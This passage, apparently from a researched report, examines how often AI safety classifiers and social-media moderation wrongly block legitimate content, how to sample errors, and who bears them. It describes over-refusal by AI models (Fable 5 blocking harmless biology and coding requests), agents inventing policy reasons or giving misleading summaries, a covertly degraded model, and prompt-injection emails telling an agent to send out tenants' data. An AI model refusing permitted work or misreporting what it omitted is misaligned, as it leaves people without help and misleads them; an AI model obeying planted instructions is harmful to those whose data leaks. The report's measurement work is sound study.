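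Cunningham and colleagues report some of the lowest recent figures. In December 2025 they ran their new filter on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, a method called shadow deployment. The filter would have refused 0.05 percent of all queries. A first stage that uses little compute flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic, and a more accurate second stage cleared nearly all of the flagged traffic. Two intermediate designs in the same paper refused slightly less, 0.036 and 0.038 percent, but needed more compute.

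The 0.05 percent figure is also a trigger rate, so it may include correct refusals. The paper compares it with the 0.38 percent published in 2025, a drop of about seven eighths. But the paper also tested its own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073 percent, and compared with that figure the drop is about a third. Trigger rates also depend on a setting that the developers choose. In most of their experiments, they adjusted each filter to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of real chats, then compared how well the filters resisted attack.

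Fable 5 has much broader filters, and many of their mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. This margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and someone who finds a small gap in the filter will often reach only harmless material. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new version that blocks their technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company says the new version also flags more harmless coding requests, but does not say how many.

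The safety margin makes it unclear what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude those requests, since Anthropic intends to block requests in the margin. A student whose biology question goes to a weaker model loses as much under either definition. An operator should therefore decide which content is acceptable in its own system and count every block of that content as a mistake.

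Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to permit more everyday health and school questions, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its testing. The new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either research or an attack). If the mix of requests stayed the same, most fallbacks before August must have been on questions that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. Changes in trigger rates rarely reveal anything about errors, and this one does only because Anthropic also described what it had stopped blocking.

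The system card comes closer to measuring a false-positive rate directly. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions with two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to select those that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known weakness. The rate is therefore calculated over work that the filter should allow. Fable 5.1 blocked much less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Using traffic from older models helps because people who expect Fable to block a request may have stopped sending it there. The main weakness is that if the sorting model mistakes defence for attack in the same way as the filter, it will leave out the sessions in which the filter is wrong.

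Outside testers have found errors concentrated in particular subjects. Before the August change, an unsigned test called *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43, or 36 percent:

- all 15 in high-school biology
- 11 of 15 in virology
- 9 of 15 in college chemistry
- 8 of 15 in college medicine
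- none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The 36 percent average is nearly meaningless, since the tester could have produced any figure from 0 to 100 percent by choosing other subjects. The results for each subject are more useful, even with only 15 questions each. In one subject, the filter blocked all 15, including a question about natural selection in giraffes. That result would be very unlikely unless the filter blocked at least three-quarters of such questions.

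An overall score can hide refusals that are concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI first let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and then counted the refusals as failures. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but on a test of graduate-level science questions the score fell from 93 to 56 percent. A law firm and a biology department that chose the model based on its overall score could therefore have very different experiences with it.

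The measured error rate also depends on whether testers count refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen genetic sequences for danger. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent and Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. Sonnet and Opus refused similar shares of the toxin sequences, 83 and 76 percent, so Sonnet's extra refusals of harmless sequences came with little or no extra caution about toxins. Testers commonly drop refusals from the calculation and report accuracy only on the sequences a model agreed to judge, which leaves out the harmless sequences it refused. Anyone comparing filters should ask for the number of refusals alongside the error rate.

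### Mistaken removals on social media

Platforms remove far more content than any of these tests covered, and Meta has published more about its mistakes than AI providers have. In January 2025, when it announced looser rules on speech, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten enforcement actions might have been errors, and it promised to make fewer. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent.

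Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. About one removal in ten was still wrong, which is the low end of January's estimate. This is compatible with a 75 percent fall in mistakes, because the number of mistakes also falls when a company removes less. The 75 percent figure and the precision figures also cover different places, so together they can't show how much Meta's judgement improved. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

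Meta also stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale, reporting on the same figures for The Post Millennial, put the number of mistaken removals at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is over half a million mistakes a day, or one in ten removals. These figures are consistent with the 0.1 percent figure because it is a share of all content, not just of removed content.

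The housing association's filter wouldn't necessarily match Meta's precision, because only one in a thousand of the association's emails is malicious. Meta counted hundreds of billions of items of content, so its roughly 53 million mistakes affected a few hundredths of a percent of them at most. With a false-positive rate of 0.03 percent, the association's filter would remove about six legitimate emails for every 19 attacks, a precision of 76 percent. At 0.1 percent, the ceiling that Meta gave, it would remove 20 legitimate emails for every 19 attacks.

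Meta's figures suggest that fewer mistakes need not mean much more harmful content. Over the same period, the company reported steady levels of rule-breaking content in most categories. Levels rose in some categories and fell in others, and Meta attributed several of these exceptions to world events or to changes in reviewer training or measurement. But Meta measures its own performance, and it calculates precision as a share of removals, which leaves out posts that are only ranked lower. Error rates can also change suddenly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives at the end of 2025.

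### Who bears the errors

The overall error rate is a poor guide to the rate for any particular group. Suppose that 1,000 of the association's emails are in languages other than English, and that the filter wrongly removes 24 of them and 76 of the remaining 19,000 or so. The overall rate is still 0.5 percent, but it is 0.4 percent for people who write in English and 2.4 percent, six times as high, for the others.

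One reason to expect gaps like this is that classifiers learn from examples, and many languages have few. EFF points to research by the Center for Democracy and Technology on four such languages in the Global South, which found persistent inequities in moderation. It also cites a 2025 declaration in which free-expression experts from the United Nations and three regional organisations warned that AI moderation can lead to excessive removal and discrimination, and that biased training data can erase linguistic and cultural diversity. The LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD is concerned that systems that handle context poorly suppress legitimate LGBTQ content while failing to stop harassment of LGBTQ people.

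These sources support the claim that filters make more mistakes with some groups' content, but they are weaker evidence of how many more. They don't give a false-positive rate for each group, and an operator can't learn how its own filter treats Somali or a regional dialect from a statement about platforms in general. Meta labels samples in many languages, but the precision figures it highlights combine all of them. So the association has to test its own filter.

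One way to test a filter for bias is to write pairs of messages that differ in a single respect. A fluent speaker could write 200 ordinary repair requests in both standard English and a dialect, or with and without a mention of the tenant's religion. If the filter treats the two versions alike, it should flag only the first about as often as it flags only the second. Suppose it flags only the dialect version in 14 pairs and only the standard version in 2. If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. A second set of pairs containing real abuse would show whether the filter misses more abuse in one version.

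Some of the people most at risk of errors share a situation rather than an identity, such as victims of violence, who quote threats, and people with serious illnesses, who describe their bodies. The test should also include real emails from tenants in these situations, with names removed, because testers tend to write tidier messages than frightened people do.

### Why few complaints can mean nothing

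The expected number of complaints about a filter is the number of errors, multiplied by the share of people who find out, multiplied by the share of those who then complain. An operator therefore can't conclude that its filter works well just because hardly anyone complains.

In the housing example, the filter wrongly removes about 100 emails a month. If one sender in 50 finds out and half of those complain, the association receives one complaint a month. If the filter makes twice as many mistakes, the association receives two, which looks like ordinary variation. If the association makes the filter harder to notice, complaints fall while the number of mistakes stays the same.

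The tenant who reported threats might write again after a week of silence, but would probably complain about a slow housing officer. Staff would record the complaint as a service problem, and nobody would connect it with the filter. Reversal rates on appeal also leave out such errors, because people can only appeal decisions they know about.

Fable 5's visible fallbacks had the opposite result. The journalist who asked about protein could see the downgrade and wrote about it, and by the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. It is unclear from the article whether the complaint caused the correction. Still, anyone could find that error by typing three words, while a tenant can't tell from sending an email that it has gone missing.

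Complaints are useful for finding kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how often the filters are wrong, because the number of affected people who never found out is unknown.

### Reading samples of removed and passed items

To measure errors without relying on complaints, staff judge some of the filter's decisions again. They check removed items to see how many were removed wrongly, and items that passed to see what the filter missed.

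Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company checks removed content, and the method is simple enough for a small organisation to copy. Reviewers take a sample of removed items and label each as a violation or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta then reports a range that reflects sampling uncertainty. These measures are easy to get backwards, and the page does so at one point when it explains a precision of 98 to 99 percent as the share of items *incorrectly* identified.

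The association could read every removal because there were only 119 a month. A larger operator needs a random sample, whose size depends on how precise the estimate must be. The table uses the standard formula with 95 percent confidence.

| What the operator wants to know | Items to read |
|---|---|
| Share of removals that were wrong, to within 10 points | 97 removed items |
| The same, to within 5 points | 385 removed items |
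| The same, to within 3 points | 1,068 removed items |
| A false-positive rate near 0.5%, to within 0.25 points | about 3,100 items from all traffic |
| The same, to within 0.1 points | about 19,100 items from all traffic |
| That fewer than 1 passed item in 1,000 is harmful | 3,000 passed items, with none harmful |

The first three rows assume a very large number of removals and the least favourable split between right and wrong. If there are only 119 removals, reading 54 of them is enough for a margin of 10 points.

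Checking removed items is also the least laborious way to estimate the false-positive rate. If staff read 54 of the 119 removed emails and find that 84 percent were legitimate, they can estimate that the filter wrongly removed between 91 and 109 emails that month. Dividing by the roughly 20,000 legitimate emails gives a rate between 0.46 and 0.54 percent. Staff would have to read about 16,700 emails to get an equally precise estimate from a random sample of all incoming mail. This method works only if the filter keeps what it removes and counts every removal, so a filter that deletes content outright is hard to assess.

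Passed items are harder to sample because misses are rare. In the housing example, one attack is hidden among 19,881 passed emails, and staff who read 1,000 of them at random have a 5 percent chance of seeing it. They can improve their chances by using the filter's scores. Emails that barely passed are more likely to be attacks, so staff read a larger share of those and weight each one by the number of emails it represents. If they read 200 of 800 borderline emails, each counts as four. They should still read some emails with low scores, since the filter may give a clever attack a low score. Staff can measure the catch rate more directly by adding known attacks to the mail in a test account.

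A small sample can also fail to show a difference that exists. The 0.38-point rise in refusals that Anthropic reported in 2025 was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. If a model refused 1 percent of conversations without a filter and 1.38 percent with one, comparing two groups of 5,000 would give a margin of error of about 0.43 points, which is larger than the difference. Detecting such a rise reliably would take nearly 13,000 conversations in each group. Over a million conversations, the same rise would mean 3,800 additional refusals.

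These sample sizes also assume that the sampled items are unrelated. Ten emails from one tenant about one dispute are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The simplest remedy is to sample tenants first, then take one email from each. *BioFirewall* handles the same problem in its genetic sequences by treating clusters as units when it calculates uncertainty.

The readers make mistakes too, and when harmful items are rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real attacks they find. If a reader wrongly labels 1 percent of legitimate emails as attacks, 1,000 passed emails will yield about ten false alarms and probably no real attack. A second person should therefore recheck every apparent miss. Mixing removed and passed emails without showing which is which also helps, because a reader who knows that the filter removed an email may be inclined to agree with the removal.

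Before a new filter goes live, an operator can test it as Cunningham and colleagues did, by running it on real traffic without letting it remove anything. Staff can then read everything it would have removed. The existing filter has to stay on during the test, or attacks will reach the agent.

Monthly samples can still miss a fault that lasts a few hours, like Meta's bug. The trigger rate is useful here because software can measure it every day without anyone judging the emails. The association's filter normally removes about four emails a day. If removals are unrelated to each other, an alarm set to go off at 12 or more a day would do so by chance only about once in three years. Either a broken filter or a wave of attacks could set it off, so someone has to read that day's removed emails to find out which it was.

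## What happens to people who are not told

An error rate measures how many legitimate emails the housing association loses, but not how the loss affects the people who wrote them. Nearly all research on this is about social media. Some researchers question users who believe that a platform has hidden their posts. Others test accounts from outside the platform to find out which it has actually restricted.

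### Surveys of users

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey of 1,006 US social-media users by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights organisation. In the survey, 9.2 percent believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year, according to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* and MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The share was 8.1 percent among Facebook users, 4.1 percent for Twitter, 3.8 percent for Instagram and 3.2 percent for TikTok.

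The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022) described the experience before using the word "shadowbanning", so respondents did not need to know the term or agree on its meaning. These figures combine people who said they had *known* that a platform was hiding their content with people who had only suspected it, and neither group had to offer proof. The description referred to posts "blocked from public view" or from other people's feeds, so users who thought their posts were merely ranked lower may have answered no.

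Thakur reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that people who believed they had been shadowbanned were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. The reasons they gave most often were their political views (39 percent) and their positions on social issues (29 percent). CDT's researcher also held two dozen interviews with people who thought this had happened to them or who worked with such people. The researcher's essay, *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, reports that many felt isolated and singled out for breaking a rule they had not known about. In the survey, however, 81 percent of users thought that shadowbanning could be justified in some cases.

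In a survey by Delmonaco and colleagues (2024), a much higher share of respondents, 21.78 percent, reported shadowbans, according to the overview *Shadowbanning*. The team had recruited more people from racial and ethnic minorities and more LGBTQ+ people than a representative sample would contain. Researchers do this to hear from enough members of small groups, but it makes the overall figure a poor estimate for users in general. The gap between 22 and 9 percent also does not show that platforms restrict these groups more than twice as often, because both surveys recorded whether people believed they had been shadowbanned. Respondents described frustration and sadness, and some said they had censored themselves, lost money or withdrawn from social media.

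### The work of getting round a suspected restriction

Surveys count people who suspect a restriction but reveal little about what they do next. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed eight creators who used social media to promote a brand or a small business. All belonged to a marginalised group and believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. Seven kept a diary for four weeks. The researchers interviewed all eight for about an hour each, and later interviewed seven of them again.

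The creators did a lot of unpaid work to avoid restrictions. A pole dancer in Sydney danced in leggings, although they hindered her movement, and changed the direction of a move to make it look less revealing. Another creator held back photographs from a new shoot because he could not tell what Instagram counted as sexual activity. Others misspelled words they thought a filter would catch.

The researchers call some of this effort misdirected labour, because creators were acting on guesses about the algorithm rather than pursuing their own goals. One creator in Toronto used a personal hashtag to test whether Instagram was ranking their posts lower. When the test seemed to confirm it, they stopped posting for two to four days, which they believed would restore their ranking sooner. Another creator posted a video the day before any image she wanted people to see. She asked, "Do these tactics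 work or are they just superstitious?", but kept using them.

Creators also promoted one another's posts and shared their viewing figures, which sometimes corrected a false suspicion. The same creator concluded that Instagram was probably not shadowbanning her, because other artists' figures showed that images were doing badly across the platform.

Several participants said they had lost customers and income because of lower visibility. The creator who posted videos before her images had more than 10,000 followers, but she largely left TikTok after her videos kept stopping at about 200 views. The dancer in Sydney had seen other dancers lose their audiences and feared the same would happen to her. Her extra work and worry were real even if no platform had restricted her.

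The study covered only eight people, all chosen because they believed they had been affected, so it can't show how common these harms are. It also can't fully separate the effect of a restriction from the effect of secrecy. A creator who receives a notice still loses viewers, but no longer has to guess why. Instagram made a rough comparison possible in December 2022, when it began letting users check whether their posts were eligible for recommendation. One participant liked being able to check, and said that on every other platform it was "purely guesswork". The guessing, the superstitions and the false theories are the harms most clearly due to secrecy.

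### What tests from outside can detect

Researchers have to test an account to find out whether a platform has restricted it. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, ran automated tests on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. The tests looked for three restrictions: an account missing from search suggestions, an account missing from search results, and posts that other users could not see.

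The researchers began with randomly chosen accounts, then added accounts that had interacted with them. In this group, 2.34 percent had at least one of the restrictions. The rate was 0.50 percent in a similar network around French members of parliament and 0.74 percent in one around famous accounts. Missing search suggestions were the most common restriction, with about 41,000 cases. Fewer than 4,000 accounts had their posts hidden.

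Twitter had attributed such cases to bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues tested a simple version of that explanation, in which a bug affects accounts at random. If that were so, a group of 703 connected accounts would contain about 16 restricted ones, but one such group contained about 319. In the random sample, accounts with a restricted neighbour were nearly four times as likely to be restricted themselves. This rules out a bug that affects accounts independently, but not a faulty rule that affects whole groups. It also doesn't show that Twitter disliked what these groups said, because spammers interact with one another, and Twitter said in 2018 that it took account of who followed a user and how others interacted with them.

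The method detects real differences in visibility, so the researchers expected no false alarms. But it can miss restrictions, because it cannot detect when Twitter shows a post in fewer people's feeds. It also covers only a single moment, so an account restricted in March and restored before the test would count as unrestricted.

*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) tested about 25,000 US accounts repeatedly in 2020 and 2021. It also tested for a fourth restriction, in which Twitter hid a reply behind a "show more replies" button. A poster on the project, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), reports that 6.2 percent of accounts had at least one restriction in six rounds of tests. This is higher than 2.34 percent partly because the researchers tested for more types of restriction and tested more often.

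Twitter was more likely to restrict accounts that behaved like bots and less likely to restrict older or verified accounts. It was also more likely to hide replies on political topics, whether they leaned left or right. These effects changed over time. For example, the hashtags #Pride and #BLM were associated with restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021, so a creator who worked out the rules in 2020 could have been following outdated ones a year later.

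*Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) measured the lower reach that the earlier tests could not detect. It used the view counts that Twitter introduced in 2022 to analyse about 40 million posts on the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election, dividing each post's views by its author's number of followers. The table gives the median for original posts, converted to an account with 1,000 followers.

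| Type of post | Views, Ukraine posts | Views, US election posts |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 246 | 56 |
| Link to a news outlet | 33 | 12 |
| Link to another website | 36 | 14 |

The gap was similar for reliable and unreliable news sources, and the study found no systematic penalty for any political side. Typical supporters and opponents of Donald Trump received almost the same number of views per follower. But some individual accounts differed greatly. The Kyiv Independent's median was about 12 times that of the Russian state outlet RT, although the two had similar numbers of followers and their readers shared posts at similar rates.

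Galeazzi and colleagues consider an intervention by the algorithm the most likely explanation, but they could not inspect the algorithm. Readers may also find posts with links less interesting, and an ordinary relevance ranking would then lower those posts too. Researchers can tell from view counts that a post reached fewer people, but not whether a filter was the cause. The method also depends on data that outsiders can no longer easily get, because the company restricted researchers' access in June 2023.

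### Why beliefs and tests give different numbers

About 4 percent of Twitter users in the CDT survey believed that the platform had shadowbanned them, while the tests found restrictions on 2.3 percent of accounts at one moment and 6.2 percent over a year. Although these figures are similar, they don't show how often a suspicion is correct, because none of these studies both asked people what they believed and tested the same people's accounts. If 40 of 1,000 users believe they have a restriction and 60 actually do, all 40 could be right, or all 40 could be wrong while the 60 restricted users suspect nothing.

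Self-reports can overstate hidden restriction because view counts fall for many other reasons, such as a dull post, a holiday or a change that affects everyone. A creator who includes more links may lose most of their viewers and blame the loss on their political views. This error is plausible because political views were the reason users suspected most often. In *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021) found little sign that right-wing accounts were more likely to be restricted, after accounting for rude language, bot-like behaviour and the size of the account's network. But a user who blamed politics could still be partly right, since Twitter was more likely to hide replies on political topics from either side. The tests covered only Twitter, while users in the CDT survey most often suspected Facebook.

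Self-reports can also understate the problem. Someone who posts twice a year to 50 friends has no usual audience size to compare with and is unlikely to notice a missing search suggestion. The CDT survey also excluded anyone who visited social media less than a few times a week, so it would have missed people who gave up on social media after their posts stopped reaching anyone.

### Blocked requests in generative AI tools

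*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of AI users. It first reviews the moderation policies of 14 online tools for generating text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney, then analyses Reddit discussions about what happened when people used such tools for creative work.

The policies said much more about what users must not do than about what they could do after a block. All 14 policies prohibited attempts to get round the tool's restrictions, and 13 disclaimed responsibility for the output or its moderation. Only five clearly described a way to appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals concerned suspended accounts, not blocked requests or removed output. Only three invited feedback on questionable content decisions. One image generator, DreamStudio, told users who were unhappy with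 a blurred picture to try another prompt.

For the second part, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums in October 2024 for words such as "censor", "flag" and "refuse". They found 5,185 posts, of which 1,123 were relevant, and analysed a random 130 of these together with 3,839 comments. The discussions covered six tools. Users described the following problems:

- decisions that ignored the creative context, for all six tools
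- blocks on harmless requests, for five
- inconsistent decisions, for five
- unclear explanations, for five
- unclear rules, for three
- ineffective appeals, for three

These figures count tools rather than people, so one complaint about Claude would add as much to the count as a thousand about ChatGPT. The search words also favoured complaints, and satisfied users had less reason to write. Even so, the researchers found examples of all six tools blocking harmful requests, and users of three tools said they were glad of the protection.

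Users often received only a general statement that they had broken a policy, or a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request", and had to work out which word, rule or stage was responsible. One ChatGPT user described rewriting a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, which used up much of their message allowance. Another wanted a portrait, but the image generator rejected the word "headshot", presumably because of its violent meaning. A third received so many warnings "for nothing" that they became afraid to try ideas and stopped using the tool.

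Some users asked the tool for a reason. When one user asked why one of four requested pencil sketches of foxes was missing, ChatGPT replied that it did not know. Other users received detailed explanations that made no sense, which fits Singh's finding that agents sometimes invent a policy reason for missing data. Without a reliable reason, users developed their own theories. One suspected that ChatGPT was stricter with people who had often tried to break its rules. Another blamed the developers' personal bias after the tool rejected prompts naming Elon Musk and Joe Rogan but allowed other famous names.

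This closely resembles the creators' experience, but nearly all of these users knew that something had been blocked. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of missing reasons, not missing notices. One exception is that users noticed, without being told, that stories came out bland or relentlessly positive. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to how developers train models, not to a filter. A search of public complaints is unlikely to find people whose content disappeared without a sign.

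### From a creator to a tenant

A creator who posts several times a week can compare each post with the last one, but a tenant who sends a single email about an emergency has nothing to compare it with. The only sign of trouble is that nobody replies, which also happens when a housing officer is ill or overworked. Creators can also pool their figures, while tenants whose emails have disappeared do not know about one another. A website owner is in much the same position as the tenant, because the server's log may show that an agent fetched a page but not that a filter discarded it before the model read it.

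Because the tenant does not know the filter exists, they are unlikely to suffer some of the harms that creators describe, such as censoring themselves to satisfy a filter or worrying about how its algorithm works. But they also have no reason to try the workarounds that sometimes help creators. If they resend the email with the same quoted threats, the filter will probably remove it again. They may then decide that the officer does not care and stop asking for help.

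The loss is also more complete, because the tenant's email had only one intended reader, while a post that reaches an eighth of its usual audience still has some readers. A creator can try again the next day with another video, but a tenant who needs protection from a neighbour may not be able to wait.

People scrolling through a social network don't expect to see every post, but the housing officer who asks for a summary of the day's emails expects it to cover all of them. If the agent wrongly reports that no tenant mentioned threats, the officer may close the matter or send help elsewhere. Singh's tests show that agents can give misleading answers like this. The tests did not include people who relied on the answers, so the resulting harm is an inference, though a plausible one.

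The evidence for each harm is therefore uneven:

| Harm | Social media | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | Creators describe it in detail | Users describe it after visible blocks |
| Self-censorship or giving up | Creators and survey respondents report it | Some users report it after visible blocks |
| False theories about the cause | Likely, since tests of Twitter and X do not support the idea of a general bias against one political side | Users speculate, and agents sometimes invent reasons |
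| Lost income or audience | Creators report it, but the studies did not check their earnings | Inferred |
| A message that its intended reader never sees | Tests found hidden posts on Twitter | Filters can cause it; harm to the sender is inferred |
| A bad decision based on an incomplete answer | These studies did not examine it | Agents give misleading answers in tests; harm from relying on them is inferred |

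An effect that has only been inferred can still be likely. People who do not know that they have lost something are harder to study, and outsiders cannot test the association's inbox the way Le Merrer and colleagues tested Twitter, but the association can. When staff find a legitimate email among the removed ones, they can check the tenant's file to see whether the tenant wrote again, how long any repair or visit was delayed, and what happened in the meantime. They would know for certain that the filter had acted, which none of the surveys or interviews with creators could establish. If they compared these cases with similar emails that arrived normally, they could also estimate how much of the delay the filter had caused.

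## Deciding whether a filter may act silently

Many people in these studies suffered because they did not know what had happened to their content, so the obvious remedy is to tell them. The main objection is that some notices would go to attackers and help them too.

### What a notice gives an attacker

Suppose a criminal sends the housing association an email with hidden instructions for its agent. If the association replies that a safety filter removed the email, the criminal learns that the association has a filter and that this version of the attack failed, and can use that to improve the next attempt. If the association doesn't reply, the criminal can't tell whether the email went to a spam folder, the agent read the instructions and ignored them, or something else went wrong, and so doesn't know what to change.

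Silent filtering can also waste an opponent's time, because someone who doesn't know about a ban may keep posting to nobody instead of opening a new account within minutes. Hojati and Nault, in *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, quote an early description of this by the software entrepreneur Michael Pryor, whose company hid unwanted posts from everyone except their authors: "They get silenced and eventually just go away."

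Silent filtering may even protect honest users. If attackers can study a filter's decisions, its developers have to block a wide margin of harmless content around the dangerous material. Hiding those decisions may make a narrower filter sufficient, which would affect fewer innocent people. This is the most serious argument for silence because notices are supposed to reduce the same harm.

However, silence hides little from an attacker who can see the result. A criminal who tells the agent to send out tenants' data knows whether the data arrived. The creators studied by Kojah and colleagues also tried different hashtags and spellings to test the filters on platforms that told them nothing, so silence probably slows adaptation more than it prevents it.

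The argument for silent filtering is strongest with bulk spam, where the senders are persistent, the messages are nearly identical and the recipients lose nothing of value. The Digital Services Act exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from its requirement that platforms send a statement of reasons.

### An economic model of shadowbanning

Hojati and Nault ask when a platform gains from hiding posts secretly instead of removing them openly, and whether its users can gain too. Their model places each user on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how extreme their posts are. Users enjoy posting, and the more extreme ones enjoy it more. They also get some value from reading, but dislike posts that are more extreme than their own. Without moderation, a user at point *x* receives

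*U*(*x*) = *αx* + *v* − (1 − *x*²)/2

Here *α* measures how much users value posting, *v* is the value of reading, and the last term is the discomfort of reading everything more extreme than *x*. People join if the total is positive. The platform is a monopoly that earns a fixed advertising fee per user, so it wants as many users as possible.

Under open removal, the platform deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Users whose posts are deleted suffer a loss *c*, assumed in the model to be larger than the value of reading, so they leave. Milder users join because the site has become more pleasant. Under shadowbanning, no user knows whether the platform is hiding posts, but all users assign the same probability that it is. This probability measures their suspicion.

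The next table applies the paper's formulas to values from one of its illustrations (*v* = 0.2, *α* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.3).

| Policy | Share of people who join |
|---|---|
| No moderation | 47% |
| Open removal | 63% |
| Shadowbanning, 10% suspicion | 51% |
| Shadowbanning, 50% suspicion | 68% |
| Shadowbanning, 70% suspicion | 75% |
| Shadowbanning, 85% suspicion | 63% |

Moderate suspicion suits the platform because mild users see a good chance that it is hiding the worst posts, so they join, while extreme users see a good chance that it isn't, so they stay. When suspicion is very high, the extreme users leave and the result is the same as under open removal. When it is very low, mild users expect no protection and many stay away. Hojati and Nault state that shadowbanning is at least as profitable as open removal, but by their own formulas the 10 percent row is an exception.

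With moderate suspicion, shadowbanning also leads to higher social welfare than open removal or no moderation. In the model, social welfare is the users' total benefit plus the platform's profit. Users can be better off under shadowbanning than under open removal if they care more about reading than posting. They are never better off than with no moderation, so any gain in social welfare over no moderation goes to the platform.

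These welfare gains depend on everyone being equally suspicious. In a second version of the model, people with more extreme posts are more suspicious, and shadowbanning never leaves users or society better off than the alternatives. This version seems more realistic, since people who have had posts removed from other sites have more reason to suspect hidden moderation. In a third version, people become more suspicious after the platform hides their posts, which may lead it to decide against shadowbanning even if suspicion was low at the start.

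The main model also assumes that the filter never makes a mistake. When Hojati and Nault allow for errors, they find that the platform uses shadowbanning only if the filter is accurate enough, whatever users believe. In most cases, shadowbanning also hides more content than open removal would remove, so an inaccurate filter can do more harm. The researchers suggest defining suitable uses, such as against bots and spam, and setting minimum accuracy standards with regular outside audits, rather than imposing a general duty to disclose.

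The model explains why a platform might prefer to filter silently, but it is a poor guide for the housing association. A tenant can't easily leave a landlord, and the association earns no advertising fees from those who stay. The model also assumes that an author loses the same amount from every hidden post, whether it is a tasteless joke or a report of threats, and whether or not the author is notified. The researchers acknowledge that users' losses may differ in practice, and that their results depend on the formula they chose for users' benefits.

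### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Three of its new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In Anthropic's own applications, these filters sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

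A fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier (the most capable) language models. It targeted requests about pipelines for initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialised chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's statement that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering but be less effective.

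According to the system card, Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt before it reached the model, using steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of trained parameters to alter its behaviour. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures as a side effect. It also reports signs of apparent distress in the model, which the launched version did not increase.

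Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also work against people willing to break them. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic later identified foreign adversaries as the main target, and that terms of service and account bans do little to stop them.

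Researchers and developers protested within hours. The next day, an Anthropic spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did in the other categories. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

The original system card listed distillation among the visible safeguards. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic also promised to tell users whenever a distillation request went to the other model. Some later press reports confuse this safeguard with the hidden one. For example, *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes the hidden safeguard as also covering distillation.

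#### Anthropic's argument and the replies

Anthropic's developer account explained why the company first made the safeguards invisible, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. Users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. "Invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly", which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. The company warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

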